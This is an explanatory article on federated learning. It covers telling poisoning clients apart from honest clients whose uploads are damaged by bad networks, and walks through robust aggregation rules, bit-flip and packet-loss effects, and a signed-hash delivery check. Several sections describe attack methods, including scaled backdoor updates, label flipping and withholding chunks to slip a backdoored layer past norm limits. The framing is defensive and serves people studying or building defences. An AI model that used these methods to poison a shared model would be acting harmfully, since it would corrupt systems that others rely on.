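# Telling malicious clients from honest clients with unstable connections in federated learning

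## Federated training, unreliable clients and malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, a vector of numbers describing how the model should change. The server combines the updates and repeats the cycle. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Google later used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard.

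The server's operator owns neither the devices nor the networks they use. Some clients lose their connection halfway through an upload. Others may send harmful updates on purpose, to make the model fail or misbehave in a particular way. The two can look much the same from the server. McMahan and colleagues listed "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a real deployment but treated them as out of scope.

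How much a server can learn about a client depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a cross-device setting, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from a cross-silo setting, with roughly 2 to 100 organisations. The server can identify each organisation, which can take part in every round. A phone typically has no identifier that the server can use and will probably take part in a training task only once, so the server has little history to judge it by.

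### One round with twenty clients

A server that needs about fifteen updates per round might invite twenty clients, because some will fail. Google's production system also invited extra clients, on a larger scale. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that 6% to 10% of devices dropped out on average and that the server typically selected 130% of its target number.

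The twenty come from devices that have checked in. In Google's case, these were phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each device downloads training instructions and the current model, a parameter vector $w_t$. It then makes several passes over its own data in small batches, taking a step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$ after each batch $b$, where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the step size. Its update, $\Delta_k$, is the model it ends with minus the model it received.

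The client then uploads its update, which is often the slowest step. The Gboard model that Bonawitz and colleagues describe had about 1.4 million parameters, or 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Uploading that much takes roughly six seconds at 1 MB/s, which McMahan and colleagues took as the typical upper limit for a client's upload speed. A phone on a weak signal may need minutes.

The server waits until a deadline. If too few clients have reported by then, it abandons the round. Say that seventeen updates have arrived, one client is still uploading and two have gone silent. Write $R$ for the seventeen and $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$. Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the standard rule, gives

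$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in R} \frac{n_k}{n_R}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n_R = \sum_{k \in R} n_k .$$

If sixteen of the clients hold 250 examples each and the last holds 1,000, the large client gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the others 0.05. The formula does not include the three missing clients, and training continues without their data.

### How clients fail and how they attack

An honest client can fail in four ways. It can be absent because the battery ran low, the network went down or the owner picked up the phone; a selected client that delivers nothing usable is called a dropout. It can be late, which makes it a straggler, and its update may be based on a model that the server has since replaced. The number of versions the update lags behind is its staleness. The update can be partial if the client sends it in chunks and some are missing at the deadline. Or it can arrive whole but with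 wrong numbers in it. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, names malfunctioning hardware and degraded connections as sources of corrupted updates, alongside malicious participants.

A malicious client can poison the shared model in several ways. In label flipping, the simplest, the attacker changes only the labels on the client's training examples, and the client then trains normally on the wrong labels. An attacker with full control of the client can skip training and write the update directly. *FLTrust* (2020) describes one such attack by Fang and colleagues, which searches for the updates that push the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on chosen inputs. In an example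 from Avent and colleagues, the finished model classifies green cars as birds and works normally on everything else. Averaging dilutes a backdoor, so the attacker multiplies the update before sending it. If twenty clients have equal weight, multiplying by twenty cancels the dilution completely.

An attacker can also send late or incomplete updates, or none at all. A malicious client that imitates a bad connection can therefore exploit any allowance the server makes for one.

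### Crash, omission and Byzantine faults

Distributed-systems theory classifies faults by what a faulty machine may do. A machine with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. A machine with an omission fault works correctly, but some of its messages never arrive. A machine with a Byzantine fault, a term dating to Lamport and colleagues in 1982, may do anything, including send plausible false messages and collude with other faulty machines. A client with poor signal has mostly omission faults. Damaged updates are harder to classify, because the client followed the protocol but the server still holds wrong numbers.

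Most of the theory of robust aggregation, meaning rules for combining updates that limit the effect of a minority of arbitrary updates, does not make these distinctions. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels, and explains that researchers typically model them all as Byzantine because the behaviour is so unpredictable. This makes mathematical sense because a proof that holds for every possible vector also holds for an empty, old or incomplete one, and nobody has to estimate failure rates or guess the attacker's plan. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) covers silence in the same way. If a Byzantine client sends nothing, the server acts as if it had sent the zero vector. The paper's examples of causes of Byzantine failures even include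 biases in how data samples are distributed across the machines, which would cover an honest client that differs from the others only in its data.

These proofs are not much help to an operator who wants to know which clients to exclude, because they bound the harm to the model without identifying the clients that cause it. They also require that at most $f$ clients be Byzantine, and every client with a bad connection counts toward that limit.

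### The basic tests

Plain averaging has no defence against even one Byzantine client. Blanchard and colleagues prove it in a line. Let the server combine $m$ updates with weights $\lambda_i$, and let the attacker, client $m$, want the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(U - \sum_{i<m} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

and gets exactly $U$. The proof grants the attacker knowledge of everyone else's updates, which is generous, but a large enough vector does plenty of damage without it.

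The cheapest countermeasure is a limit on length. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) sets a threshold $M$ and replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)} ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. With $M = 3$, an update of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 2 passes unchanged. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows $M$ and stays within it. So the limit caps what each client can do in a round, and a careful attacker never trips it.

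Length leaves out direction, and for that the usual measure is cosine similarity to some reference vector $r$:

$$c_i = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, r\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|r\|} .$$

The cosine similarity between an update and the reference $r$ is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Multiplying an update by twenty does not change this value, so servers tend to pair it with a norm limit. The reliability of the comparison depends on where $r$ comes from, because if $r$ is an average of the clients' own updates, the attackers have influenced it.

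Coordinate-wise rules need no reference because they treat each model parameter separately. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' proposed values, while the trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest. Suppose five clients propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50. The mean is −9.16, but the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$ is also 1.0, though it drops an honest client's 1.2 along with the −50. Because $\beta$ must be at least as large as the share of malicious clients, the operator has to guess that share in advance.

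Yin and colleagues worked out how well any such rule can do. With $m$ clients holding $s$ examples each, a fraction $\alpha$ of them Byzantine, no method can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}$$

for strongly convex problems (those with a single, well-curved minimum). The trimmed mean reaches that order, and the median does too when each client has enough data. The result assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

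Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the sum ran over everybody, some attackers could send remote vectors that drag the centre of the whole group away, and one more could sit at the new centre and win. Krum needs $2f + 2 < m$, so with twenty updates it tolerates at most eight Byzantine clients. A later variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the $m - f$ nearest updates and works for any $f < m/2$, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) is still analysing MultiKrum, a relative of the rule.

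Counting unreliable clients as Byzantine also makes the condition in Krum's proof harder to meet. The proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) to stay below a certain fraction of the gradient's length. For $m = 20$ clients, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues gives a limit of about 14% when two are Byzantine. If three honest clients with bad connections are also counted, so that $f = 5$, the limit falls to about 9%. At $f = 8$ it is 3.5%. Krum does not necessarily fail above these limits, but the proof no longer applies.

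*FLTrust* starts from a different place, a small clean dataset that the server collects itself. About 100 examples can be enough. The server trains on this root dataset just as a client would and obtains its own update $g_0$. It gives each client a trust score $TS_i = \max(0, c_i)$, with $g_0$ as the reference in the cosine, rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, and takes the weighted average:

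$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i .$$

An update that points away from $g_0$ gets zero weight, and one that an attacker has enlarged is scaled back to normal size. The operator does not have to guess the number of attackers. But someone has to collect the clean data, and its distribution must not differ too much from that of the clients as a whole. Employees can type some text for a keyboard model, but it is harder to see who could supply a representative sample for a federation of hospitals.

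All of these tests, as described here, require access to individual updates. Many systems hide those updates from the server because they can leak information about the data behind them. These systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out that the server then cannot detect an anomalous update unless the protocol itself includes the check. Avent and colleagues mention cryptographic range proofs as a way to enforce a norm limit under secure aggregation, though efficient versions were still a research problem in 2019.

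### Honest updates already differ

These tests all measure how unusual an update is, but honest updates can also be very unusual. Clients in federated learning hold non-IID data, meaning that the distribution differs between clients. For example, each phone records one person's habits, and each hospital records its own patients. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where the error a client minimises on its own data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the error over all clients' data, so two honest clients can send updates that point in quite different directions.

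Taking the median can remove honest clients' influence even when no attacker is present. Suppose nine of twenty clients use a certain word often and push one parameter up by 1, while the other eleven never use it and leave the parameter at 0. The mean is 0.45, but the median is 0, so the nine clients have no influence on that parameter. Avent and colleagues warn that a robust rule may mistake a long tail of such users for noise. They also cite experiments by Fang and colleagues in which several Byzantine-resilient rules did little against poisoning in federated learning.

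Unusual data and bad connections tend to occur together. *Federated Learning* (Li, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of devices in remote areas, which are more likely to drop out because of poor networks. If people there also write or live differently, their clients will be both unreliable and statistically unusual, and a server that adds up suspicious signs will count both against them.

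### Two errors and their costs

For a given test a server uses to judge clients, a stricter threshold admits fewer attackers but punishes more honest clients. Which of these errors is worse depends partly on how many clients of each kind there are.

Admitting an attacker can ruin the model if the server uses plain averaging. A backdoor is arguably worse, because overall accuracy stays high and the operator has no obvious reason to investigate. Avent and colleagues cite work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which attackers who controlled two of the twenty participating clients planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

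The harm from a false positive, where the server treats an honest client as malicious, is easier to overlook. In a large phone network, discarding one update hardly matters, since Bonawitz and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond a few hundred devices per round. But if the server repeatedly excludes the same sort of client, the model gradually stops reflecting those users. Malinovskii notes that a device's hardware often correlates with its owner's socioeconomic status, so the excluded users are not a random sample. Among twenty hospitals, a single wrongful exclusion removes a twentieth of the participants, and possibly the only one that treats a certain group of patients.

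False positives also help the attacker. If five of twenty clients are malicious, they make up 25% of the federation. Wrongly banning four honest clients for their bad connections raises that share to 31% and lowers the number of Byzantine clients that Krum can tolerate from eight to six.

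## Why a damaged upload can look like poisoning

A bad connection can distort the result of a poisoning test only if it changes the numbers that reach the server, and it usually does not. Most federated systems upload over TCP, the standard internet protocol that resends lost packets and delivers data in the right order. *EDEN* (2021), which proposes a compression method for federated learning, describes such reliable delivery as the typical assumption in the field. When delivery is reliable, a client with a terrible signal may send its update late or not at all, but any update that arrives is intact.

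### Where partial and altered updates come from

Partial updates can occur when the application itself splits the upload into chunks. *A Modified UDP for Federated Learning Packet Transmissions* (2022) describes an example built on UDP, a lighter protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive. The client numbers its packets, the server asks for the missing numbers, and the client retries up to three times. If packets are still missing and the server proceeds without them, it uses a partial update.

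Other systems accept some loss on purpose, to save time. *AggregaThor* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) modified TensorFlow so that workers could send gradients over UDP, and reported a sixfold speed-up on saturated networks. In *Partially-Observable Transmission Control for UAV-Enabled Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (2026), sensors send each update to a drone by radio as $C$ contiguous packets. If each packet gets through independently with probability $R$, the number that arrive follows a binomial distribution with mean $CR$, so a client that sends 100 packets over a link with 70% delivery will usually get between 60 and 80 across.

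Accepting uploads with gaps lets a server use updates it would otherwise discard. The Gboard model's 5.6 megabytes fill about 3,700 packets of 1,500 bytes. If the network loses one packet in a thousand and clients don't resend lost packets, the chance that all of them arrive is $0.999^{3700}$, or about 2%. A server that accepted only complete updates would discard nearly all of them, although each upload lacks only a thousandth of its content on average. Resending solves this, but *Feature-based Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) points out that the extra traffic is greater for methods with larger payloads.

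Radio links also flip individual bits. Many protocols attach a checksum to each packet and drop any packet that fails it, so damaged packets are lost instead of being delivered with errors. *Federated Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) gives the probability of losing a packet of $N$ bits as $1-(1-p_e)^N$, where $p_e$ is the chance that any one bit flips. At one error per 100,000 bits, about 11% of 12,000-bit packets are lost. In *Towards Communication-Learning Trade-off for Federated Learning at the Network Edge* (2022), the base station leaves out the whole gradient if it arrives with errors, so the client becomes a dropout for that round.

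Numbers altered in transit therefore reach the receiver only in fairly special systems. Some protocols for error-tolerant applications let damaged bits through. Some analogue radio schemes map parameter values directly onto the signal, so noise affects every parameter. In peer-to-peer federations, which have no central server, models pass from client to client and can pick up noise at each hop.

### How bad a network has to be

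*Surviving the Edge* (Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues, 2026) measured how bad network conditions can get before federated learning over TCP fails. The researchers ran Flower, a federated learning framework, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each client ran in a container with half a virtual processor core, roughly the power of the weakest Raspberry Pi. The network started with no packet loss and less than 5 milliseconds of delay. The researchers then added delay and loss at the server's network interface with NetEm, a Linux tool, and shut down clients with Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool.

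Packet loss below 30% had no effect on training because TCP resent the missing packets. Between 30% and 50%, accuracy fell by only 0.3%, but training time rose by 220% because many of the resent packets were lost too. Above 50%, training failed because the buffers that hold packets while the system waits for missing ones had run out of space.

One-way delays of up to 5 seconds slowed training, and longer ones stopped it because Linux closed the connections before they had fully opened. Losing clients did less harm. With Flower set to continue as long as 10% of clients were available, accuracy held up until about 90% had failed, though training took 23% longer.

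The study compares these limits with conditions in Africa, where it puts average latency at 280 milliseconds, against 45 in North America and 30 in Europe:

| | Africa, urban | Africa, rural | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (ms) | 100–300 | 500–3,000 | 50–100 |
| Packet loss | 5–10% | 10–30% | under 1% |
| Internet shutdowns | Frequent | Severe | Rare |

Even the rural figures, up to 30% packet loss and 3 seconds of delay, are within the range where Flower could still train. Clients on these connections would send correct updates slowly and disconnect during shutdowns. A poor connection over TCP is therefore a weak explanation for an update with abnormal values.

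I would not carry the exact thresholds over to other systems.

The MNIST model is small (ten clients exchange about 3 megabytes in total per round), and a larger upload gives the network more time to fail. NetEm also degraded every client's connection equally, whereas in a real federation a few clients have most of the connection problems. Adjusting three TCP settings, which control connection attempts and the probes that keep idle connections open, shortened training at high latency but did almost nothing against packet loss.

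### The geometry of missing values

Suppose now that an update $\Delta$ does arrive with gaps and the server fills them with zeros to get $\Delta'$. The two vectors agree wherever $\Delta'$ is not zero, so their inner product is just $\|\Delta'\|^2$. If the update's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, losing a fraction $p$ of them leaves $1-p$ of it. Hence

$$\|\Delta'\| = \sqrt{1-p}\,\|\Delta\|, \qquad \cos(\Delta',\Delta) = \frac{\|\Delta'\|^2}{\|\Delta'\|\,\|\Delta\|} = \sqrt{1-p}, \qquad \|\Delta-\Delta'\| = \sqrt{p}\,\|\Delta\| .$$

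When 30% of its values are missing, the update keeps 84% of its length, has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the original, and has an error equal to 55% of the original length. The error grows quickly at first, reaching 10% when only 1% of the values are lost.

The even spread is a generous assumption. Programs usually store a neural network layer by layer, so a contiguous chunk tends to hold neighbouring parameters from one layer, and some layers change far more than others in a round. The formulas still work if $p$ stands for the share of squared length that went missing. Take a layer with 5% of the parameters and 60% of the squared length. Without it, the norm and the cosine both drop to 0.63 and the error rises to 0.77, though the server's log shows that 95% of the upload arrived. (*EDEN* applies a random rotation before sending, which spreads the content out.)

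The error is much larger if clients send their whole model instead of the update. The server subtracts the old model to recover the update, so any missing weight it has filled with a zero becomes the old weight with its sign flipped. Say the weights have 100 times the norm of the update. Losing 1% of them creates an error of about $\sqrt{0.01}\times 100 = 10$ times the update's norm. The recovered update is then about ten times too long and has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the true one. In a plain average over twenty equal clients, it would shrink each affected weight by about a twentieth. The server could avoid this large error by filling the gaps from its own copy of the old model.

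Compression can also magnify a small loss. Many compressed formats need the earlier bytes to decode the later ones, so one lost chunk can make everything after it unreadable. If the chunk was 40% of the way through, the server loses 60% of the update. A decoder that keeps going after the gap might put the later values in the wrong places. Damaskinos and colleagues warn of a similar problem with UDP packets that arrive out of order, which is why selective averaging, where the server skips missing values, needs sequence numbers. If a fraction $q$ of the values lands in unrelated positions, the norm does not change, the cosine falls to about $1-q$ and the error is about $\sqrt{2q}$ of the original length. At $q = 0.6$ the error is about 1.1 times the original length, which is larger than if the server had received nothing.

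### One flipped bit

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. An error in the fraction stays small. But the exponent sets a power of two, so flipping its bit $j$ (counting from 0) multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ or $2^{-2^j}$, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows. *Federated Hyperdimensional Computing* gives an extreme example of a single flip turning a weight of 0.15625 into $5.3\times10^{37}$.

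That was the top exponent bit. For the same number, flipping either of the two lowest exponent bits would only double or quadruple it, and flipping any of the other five would shrink it to a sixteenth or less. Most bit errors are therefore harmless, but a few can ruin the model. If one client in a hundred sends the corrupted weight, plain averaging still sets that weight to $5.3\times10^{35}$ in the shared model, which every client uses to start the next round. With a 20-million-parameter model and 100 clients, an error rate of one bit in a billion would flip the top exponent bit about twice per round.

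This seems to clash with the experiments of Qu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, where five clients trained successfully on MNIST with one uploaded bit in ten wrong. The number format probably explains the difference. Their analysis puts the expected squared error of a parameter at

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{BER}\cdot \mathrm{range}^2 ,$$

where BER is the bit error rate and the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values sent. That fits fixed-point numbers, in which a flipped bit cannot push a value outside the range. It does not fit floating-point numbers.

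The formula also explains why, in their results, the tolerable error rate fell from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-3}$ when the clients sent whole weights. The range of whole weights was about ten times wider, and the formula squares the range, so it predicts a hundredfold drop. *Free Privacy Protection for Wireless Federated Learning* (2025) also uses fixed-point numbers, and it does not transmit the sign and exponent bits, so channel noise cannot flip them.

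### Which tests raise an alarm

The table shows the results of four of the basic tests on an honest update with each kind of damage. Norms are relative to the intact update's norm. The cosine column assumes the intact update has a cosine of 0.5 with the server's reference and the damage is unrelated to the reference.

| Damage | Norm limit | Cosine | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
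| 30% of the update missing | 0.84, no alarm | 0.42, slightly low | Zeros look ordinary | Depends on how similar honest updates are |
| Layer with 60% of squared length missing | 0.63, no alarm | 0.32, low | Zeros look ordinary | Depends on how similar honest updates are |
| 60% of values in the wrong places | 1.0, no alarm | 0.20, very low | Values look ordinary in size | Higher score |
| 1% of whole weights missing | 10, alarm | 0.05, alarm | Ignores most of the affected values | Alarm |
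| Top exponent bit flipped | Enormous, alarm | Near 0, alarm | Ignores one value | Alarm |

A norm limit misses every kind of gap in an update, since gaps only make the update shorter. When an update does exceed the limit, clipping may not be enough. After clipping, the update with missing weights has a normal length, but about 99% of its squared length is still error. The cosine is more informative. *FLTrust*, which bases its trust scores on the cosine, would cut that client's score to about a tenth of its usual value, while the client with 30% of its update missing would lose only 16%.

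The median doesn't flag clients, because it is computed separately for each parameter. If a flipped bit makes one value extreme, that value has little effect on the median, and the client's other values still count. Zeros that stand for missing data can do more harm, because honest values often lie on both sides of zero and a zero can land in the middle, where it has the most influence. Suppose five clients propose −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for a parameter, giving a median of 0.2. If the last client's value goes missing and the server writes 0 instead, the median becomes 0.

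Krum's behaviour is stranger. Let all honest updates have length 1 and let any two of them have cosine similarity $c$. Two intact updates are then a squared distance of $2(1-c)$ apart. If client $i$ loses an evenly spread fraction $p$, its squared distance from an intact update becomes

$$\|\Delta'_i-\Delta_j\|^2 = (1-p) + 1 - 2(1-p)c = 2(1-c) + p(2c-1).$$

The sign of the last term depends on whether $c$ is above one half. At $c = 0.8$, losing 30% of the update raises the squared distance from 0.40 to 0.58, so Krum will not select the damaged update. At $c = 0.2$, the same loss lowers the squared distance from 1.60 to 1.42, so Krum selects the damaged update over all the intact ones. An empty update would have an even smaller squared distance of 1, and if Krum selected it, the model would not change.

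Low similarity is expected when clients hold very different data, but it falls outside the conditions of Krum's proof. With twenty clients, two of them Byzantine, the proof requires honest updates to stay within about 14% of the true gradient, which makes $c$ about 0.98. At that similarity, losing 30% of an update multiplies the squared distance by more than eight, so Krum clearly flags an honest client.

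### When noise makes the attacker look better

Damage can also help a real attacker by making honest clients look worse. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a ring of 100 peers, 33 of them Byzantine, that passed whole models over noisy analogue links. Each peer built its next model from those it received and trained it further, so noise accumulated. By their formula, the number of past hops whose noise still affects a nearly trained model is about $1/(2\eta h)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With their settings, this number grows from about 17 at the start to about 270 after 500 rounds, because the step size shrinks.

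Their "hidden" attackers behaved honestly for 20 rounds, then sent the average of the honest models with one parameter shifted by a large amount. Averaging reduces noise, so apart from that parameter the malicious model was less noisy than any honest one. A peer that picks the model with the lowest error on its own data will tend to pick the attacker's.

*FedSharp* looks for the single large shift. Let $v$ be the difference between a received model and the coordinate-wise median of all the received models, and let $d$ be the number of parameters. The peak test computes

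$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\max_k |v_k|}{\|v\|}$$

and rejects the model if $R$ exceeds $2.5\sqrt{2\ln d}$. For their MNIST network the threshold was 11.94. Gaussian noise spread over all the parameters gives a value of about 5, and a deviation in one parameter alone could reach about 300. With this test, and by averaging many of the remaining models, *FedSharp* reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST. Basil, an earlier method that picks a single model, reached 29.4% to 38.1%.

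Attackers were not the only reason for Basil's poor result. When they sent random vectors, Basil rejected every malicious model, but its accuracy still collapsed, much as it did with no attackers present. An operator who saw only the accuracy curve might well have suspected an attack. The peak test can also confuse damage with poisoning, because a flipped exponent bit in an honest model produces the same isolated spike in $R$ as the hidden attack.

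### Damage as mild poisoning

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), suggested treating this sort of corruption as "mild forms" of poisoning and using the same defences against it. They expected methods built for the worst case to handle accidents too. But they cautioned that few defences had proved robust in federated settings, that some might need too much computation, and that ordinary averaging might tolerate small amounts of noise anyway.

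The evidence supports the last of these doubts fairly well. Qu and colleagues found that when 10% of uploaded bits were wrong, the model steadily improved as the number of clients rose from one to eight, because errors in different clients tend to affect different parameters and average out. In *Resilient Federated Learning on Embedded Devices with Constrained Network Connectivity*, Li, Liu and colleagues ran ten clients and found that having 10% to 20% of them drop out, or deliver updates only every other round, made a negligible difference in most cases.

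These errors differ from an attack of the same size mainly because they are independent. If twenty clients each make an unrelated random error of length 1, the error in the average has a length of about 0.22, whereas twenty colluding clients can keep it at 1 by all sending the same error. Zero-filling doesn't average out because it always pulls towards zero, but if the gaps are random, it mostly just slows training.

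With a flipped exponent bit, or gaps in an upload of whole weights, a single honest client can damage a plain average more than a careful attacker who stays within the norm limit. Reusing poisoning defences is good advice in these cases, because the median, or a norm limit with a cosine check, will protect the model whatever the cause. The advice is less reliable for ordinary gaps. Krum, for example, tends to select incomplete updates.

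Damaskinos and colleagues took the idea furthest. They write in their conference poster that "unreliable communication can be viewed as a Byzantine fault", and their system can fill lost values with random numbers and rely on the robust rule to handle them. The guarantee holds only if at most $f$ links are unreliable. With twenty workers, that limit is eight under Krum and four under Bulyan, a stricter rule that they also implemented. A cluster's operator can choose which links to run over UDP, but the number of bad links in a federation of phones depends on where people are.

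This resemblance doesn't justify giving the two clients the same penalty. A robust rule limits the influence of one vector in one round, so the cause of the damage hardly matters. A ban or a lower reputation rests on a prediction about the client's future updates, so the cause matters a great deal. A client that lost three chunks in a tunnel will probably send a good update tomorrow. The same low cosine similarity can also support different conclusions. *FlTrust* uses it to limit malicious clients, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues use it, together with bandwidth, to decide whose updates are worth sending.

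An operator cannot excuse every incomplete update, because an attacker can withhold chunks deliberately, for instance by sending only the layer that carries a backdoor and letting the rest appear lost. The partial update has a smaller norm than the full one, so it passes the norm limit more easily. To check, the server can ask for the missing chunks, or compare a hash of what the client sent with a hash of what arrived. If the network caused the anomaly, it will disappear once the server has an intact copy, but a poisoned update will still look anomalous.

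## Checking delivery before judging content

Poisoning tests can give misleading results on an incomplete update, so the server should first establish whether it holds everything the client meant to send. It can do this in five steps:

1. The client writes its finished update to a file in a fixed format and cuts the file into chunks. It computes a cryptographic hash of each chunk, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any bit of the chunk changes.
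2. The client signs a list containing its identity, the round, the model version it started from, the file's length and all the chunk hashes. It sends this list first.
3. The server verifies the signature, hashes each chunk as it arrives and compares the result with the list.
4. The server requests missing or mismatched chunks again until the deadline.
5. If every chunk matches, the server assembles the update and runs the poisoning tests. Otherwise it records the update as incomplete and draws no conclusion about the client's intent.

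Signing the list commits the client to one update before it learns which chunks the server lacks, so it cannot change the values when it resends them. The round number prevents anyone from passing off an old update as a new one. An attacker also gains nothing by sending only a backdoored layer, because the server does not use incomplete updates. This also excludes honest clients that never complete an upload, even though their partial updates may be useful.

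### What a checksum, a code, a signature and a root prove

A checksum is a short number that anyone can compute from the data with a public formula. If it matches, accidental damage is unlikely, because a 32-bit checksum misses roughly one random error in four billion. It does not protect against deliberate changes, because whoever alters a chunk can compute a new checksum for it.

A message authentication code (MAC) requires a secret key that the client and the server share. A valid code shows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody without the key has changed it since. But the server also has the key and could have written the message itself, so the code cannot settle a dispute between a hospital and the server's operator over who wrote it.

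A digital signature can settle such a dispute, because only the client holds the private key and anyone can verify the signature with the public one. In Chakraborty and Boudguiga's *A Decentralized Federated Learning using Reputation*, clients register public keys and publish a commitment to each update, which others can use as evidence if a client later denies having sent a malformed one. But a signature identifies only the key, so malware on an honest owner's phone can also produce valid signatures. Where phones have no lasting identity, a key made for a single round ties the chunks to the list but gives the server no record of the phone's earlier rounds.

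A Merkle root compresses the whole list into one hash. The client hashes the chunk hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. This value commits the client to every chunk and to their order. To check one of 45 chunks against the root, the server needs six other hashes. At this size the plain list is simpler, since it is only 1,440 bytes. A tree makes more sense if the server has to verify 1,500-byte packets individually before a full list has arrived. However, 45 MB fills about 30,000 packets, and each would need 15 extra hashes, or 480 bytes.

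### Forty-five chunks

A model with 11.2 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, produces an update of about 45 MB, or 45 chunks of 1 MB. If each chunk fails independently with probability $p$ and the client may retry it $r$ times, the whole update arrives with probability

$$\big(1 - p^{\,r+1}\big)^{45}.$$

| Retries per chunk | 2% of chunks fail | 20% of chunks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
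| 1 | 98% | 16% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 70% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 93% |

If 2% of chunks fail and the server allows no retries, about eight of twenty invited clients will deliver complete updates on average. Allowing one retry per chunk raises that to nearly twenty and adds little traffic, because a client resends only 0.9 chunks on average. Restarting the whole upload after every failure would take about 2.5 attempts, or roughly 110 MB.

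The right-hand column is a reason to set a deadline rather than a fixed number of retries. A limit of one retry would reject 84% of the updates from a client with a 20% failure rate, even though it seems generous for a client with a 2% failure rate. The deadline has to allow for slow links. Sending 45 MB takes 45 seconds at 1 MB/s and seven and a half minutes at 0.1 MB/s.

Real failures also tend to cluster. If a phone loses its signal for a minute, an immediate retry will probably fail too, so the 98% is optimistic. Spacing out the retries helps, as does letting the client resume after it reconnects.

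### Resending or adding redundancy

Retransmission needs a return message for every gap, and each one takes time on a slow link. Forward error correction avoids these messages by sending spare data in advance. With a suitable code, the client turns its 45 chunks into 48, and the server can rebuild the update from any 45 of them. At a 2% failure rate, this also succeeds 98% of the time, with about 7% more traffic. At 20%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time, so the operator has to know the failure rate beforehand.

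Fountain codes remove the need for that guess. The sender keeps generating new coded packets until the receiver signals that it has collected slightly more packets than the original data filled, no matter which ones. *Efficient Distributed Learning Over Lossy Wireless Networks* (Paolini, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compared RaptorQ, a fountain code, over UDP with ordinary TCP while training a small digit classifier. With the fountain code, clients sent about 12% fewer packets at 10% packet loss and about 84% fewer at 90% loss.

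The fountain code was slower, however. Decoding made a transfer take about 157% longer than TCP at 10% loss and still 19% longer on the client side at 90%. So the code saves radio traffic and perhaps battery, but in these tests it would not have helped anyone meet a deadline. (TCP kept working at 90% loss here, well beyond the point at which training failed for Mwanje and colleagues.)

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On model transmission strategies in federated learning with lossy communications*, tuned compression, forward error correction and retransmission together at loss rates of 10% to 50%. Within a fixed training time, their system improved accuracy by 3.91% on average over existing methods, or cut traffic by 34% to 48%.

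Redundancy complicates the hash check a little. Each repair packet mixes data from several chunks, so one altered packet can corrupt much of the decoded file. The signed list covers only the original chunks, so the server could detect the damage but not identify the packet that caused it. A MAC on every packet lets the server discard any altered packet before decoding.

### What the outcomes show about intent

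| Outcome | What it shows | What it does not show | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chunks | The server lacks part of the update | Anything about intent | Request them again; at the deadline, record the update as incomplete |
| A chunk fails its hash | The bytes received differ from those the client committed to | Whether the network, a faulty device or the client changed them | Check the MAC and request the chunk again |
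| Complete but outlying | The network did not cause the anomaly | Whether the cause is poisoning, unusual data or a fault on the device | Run the poisoning tests |
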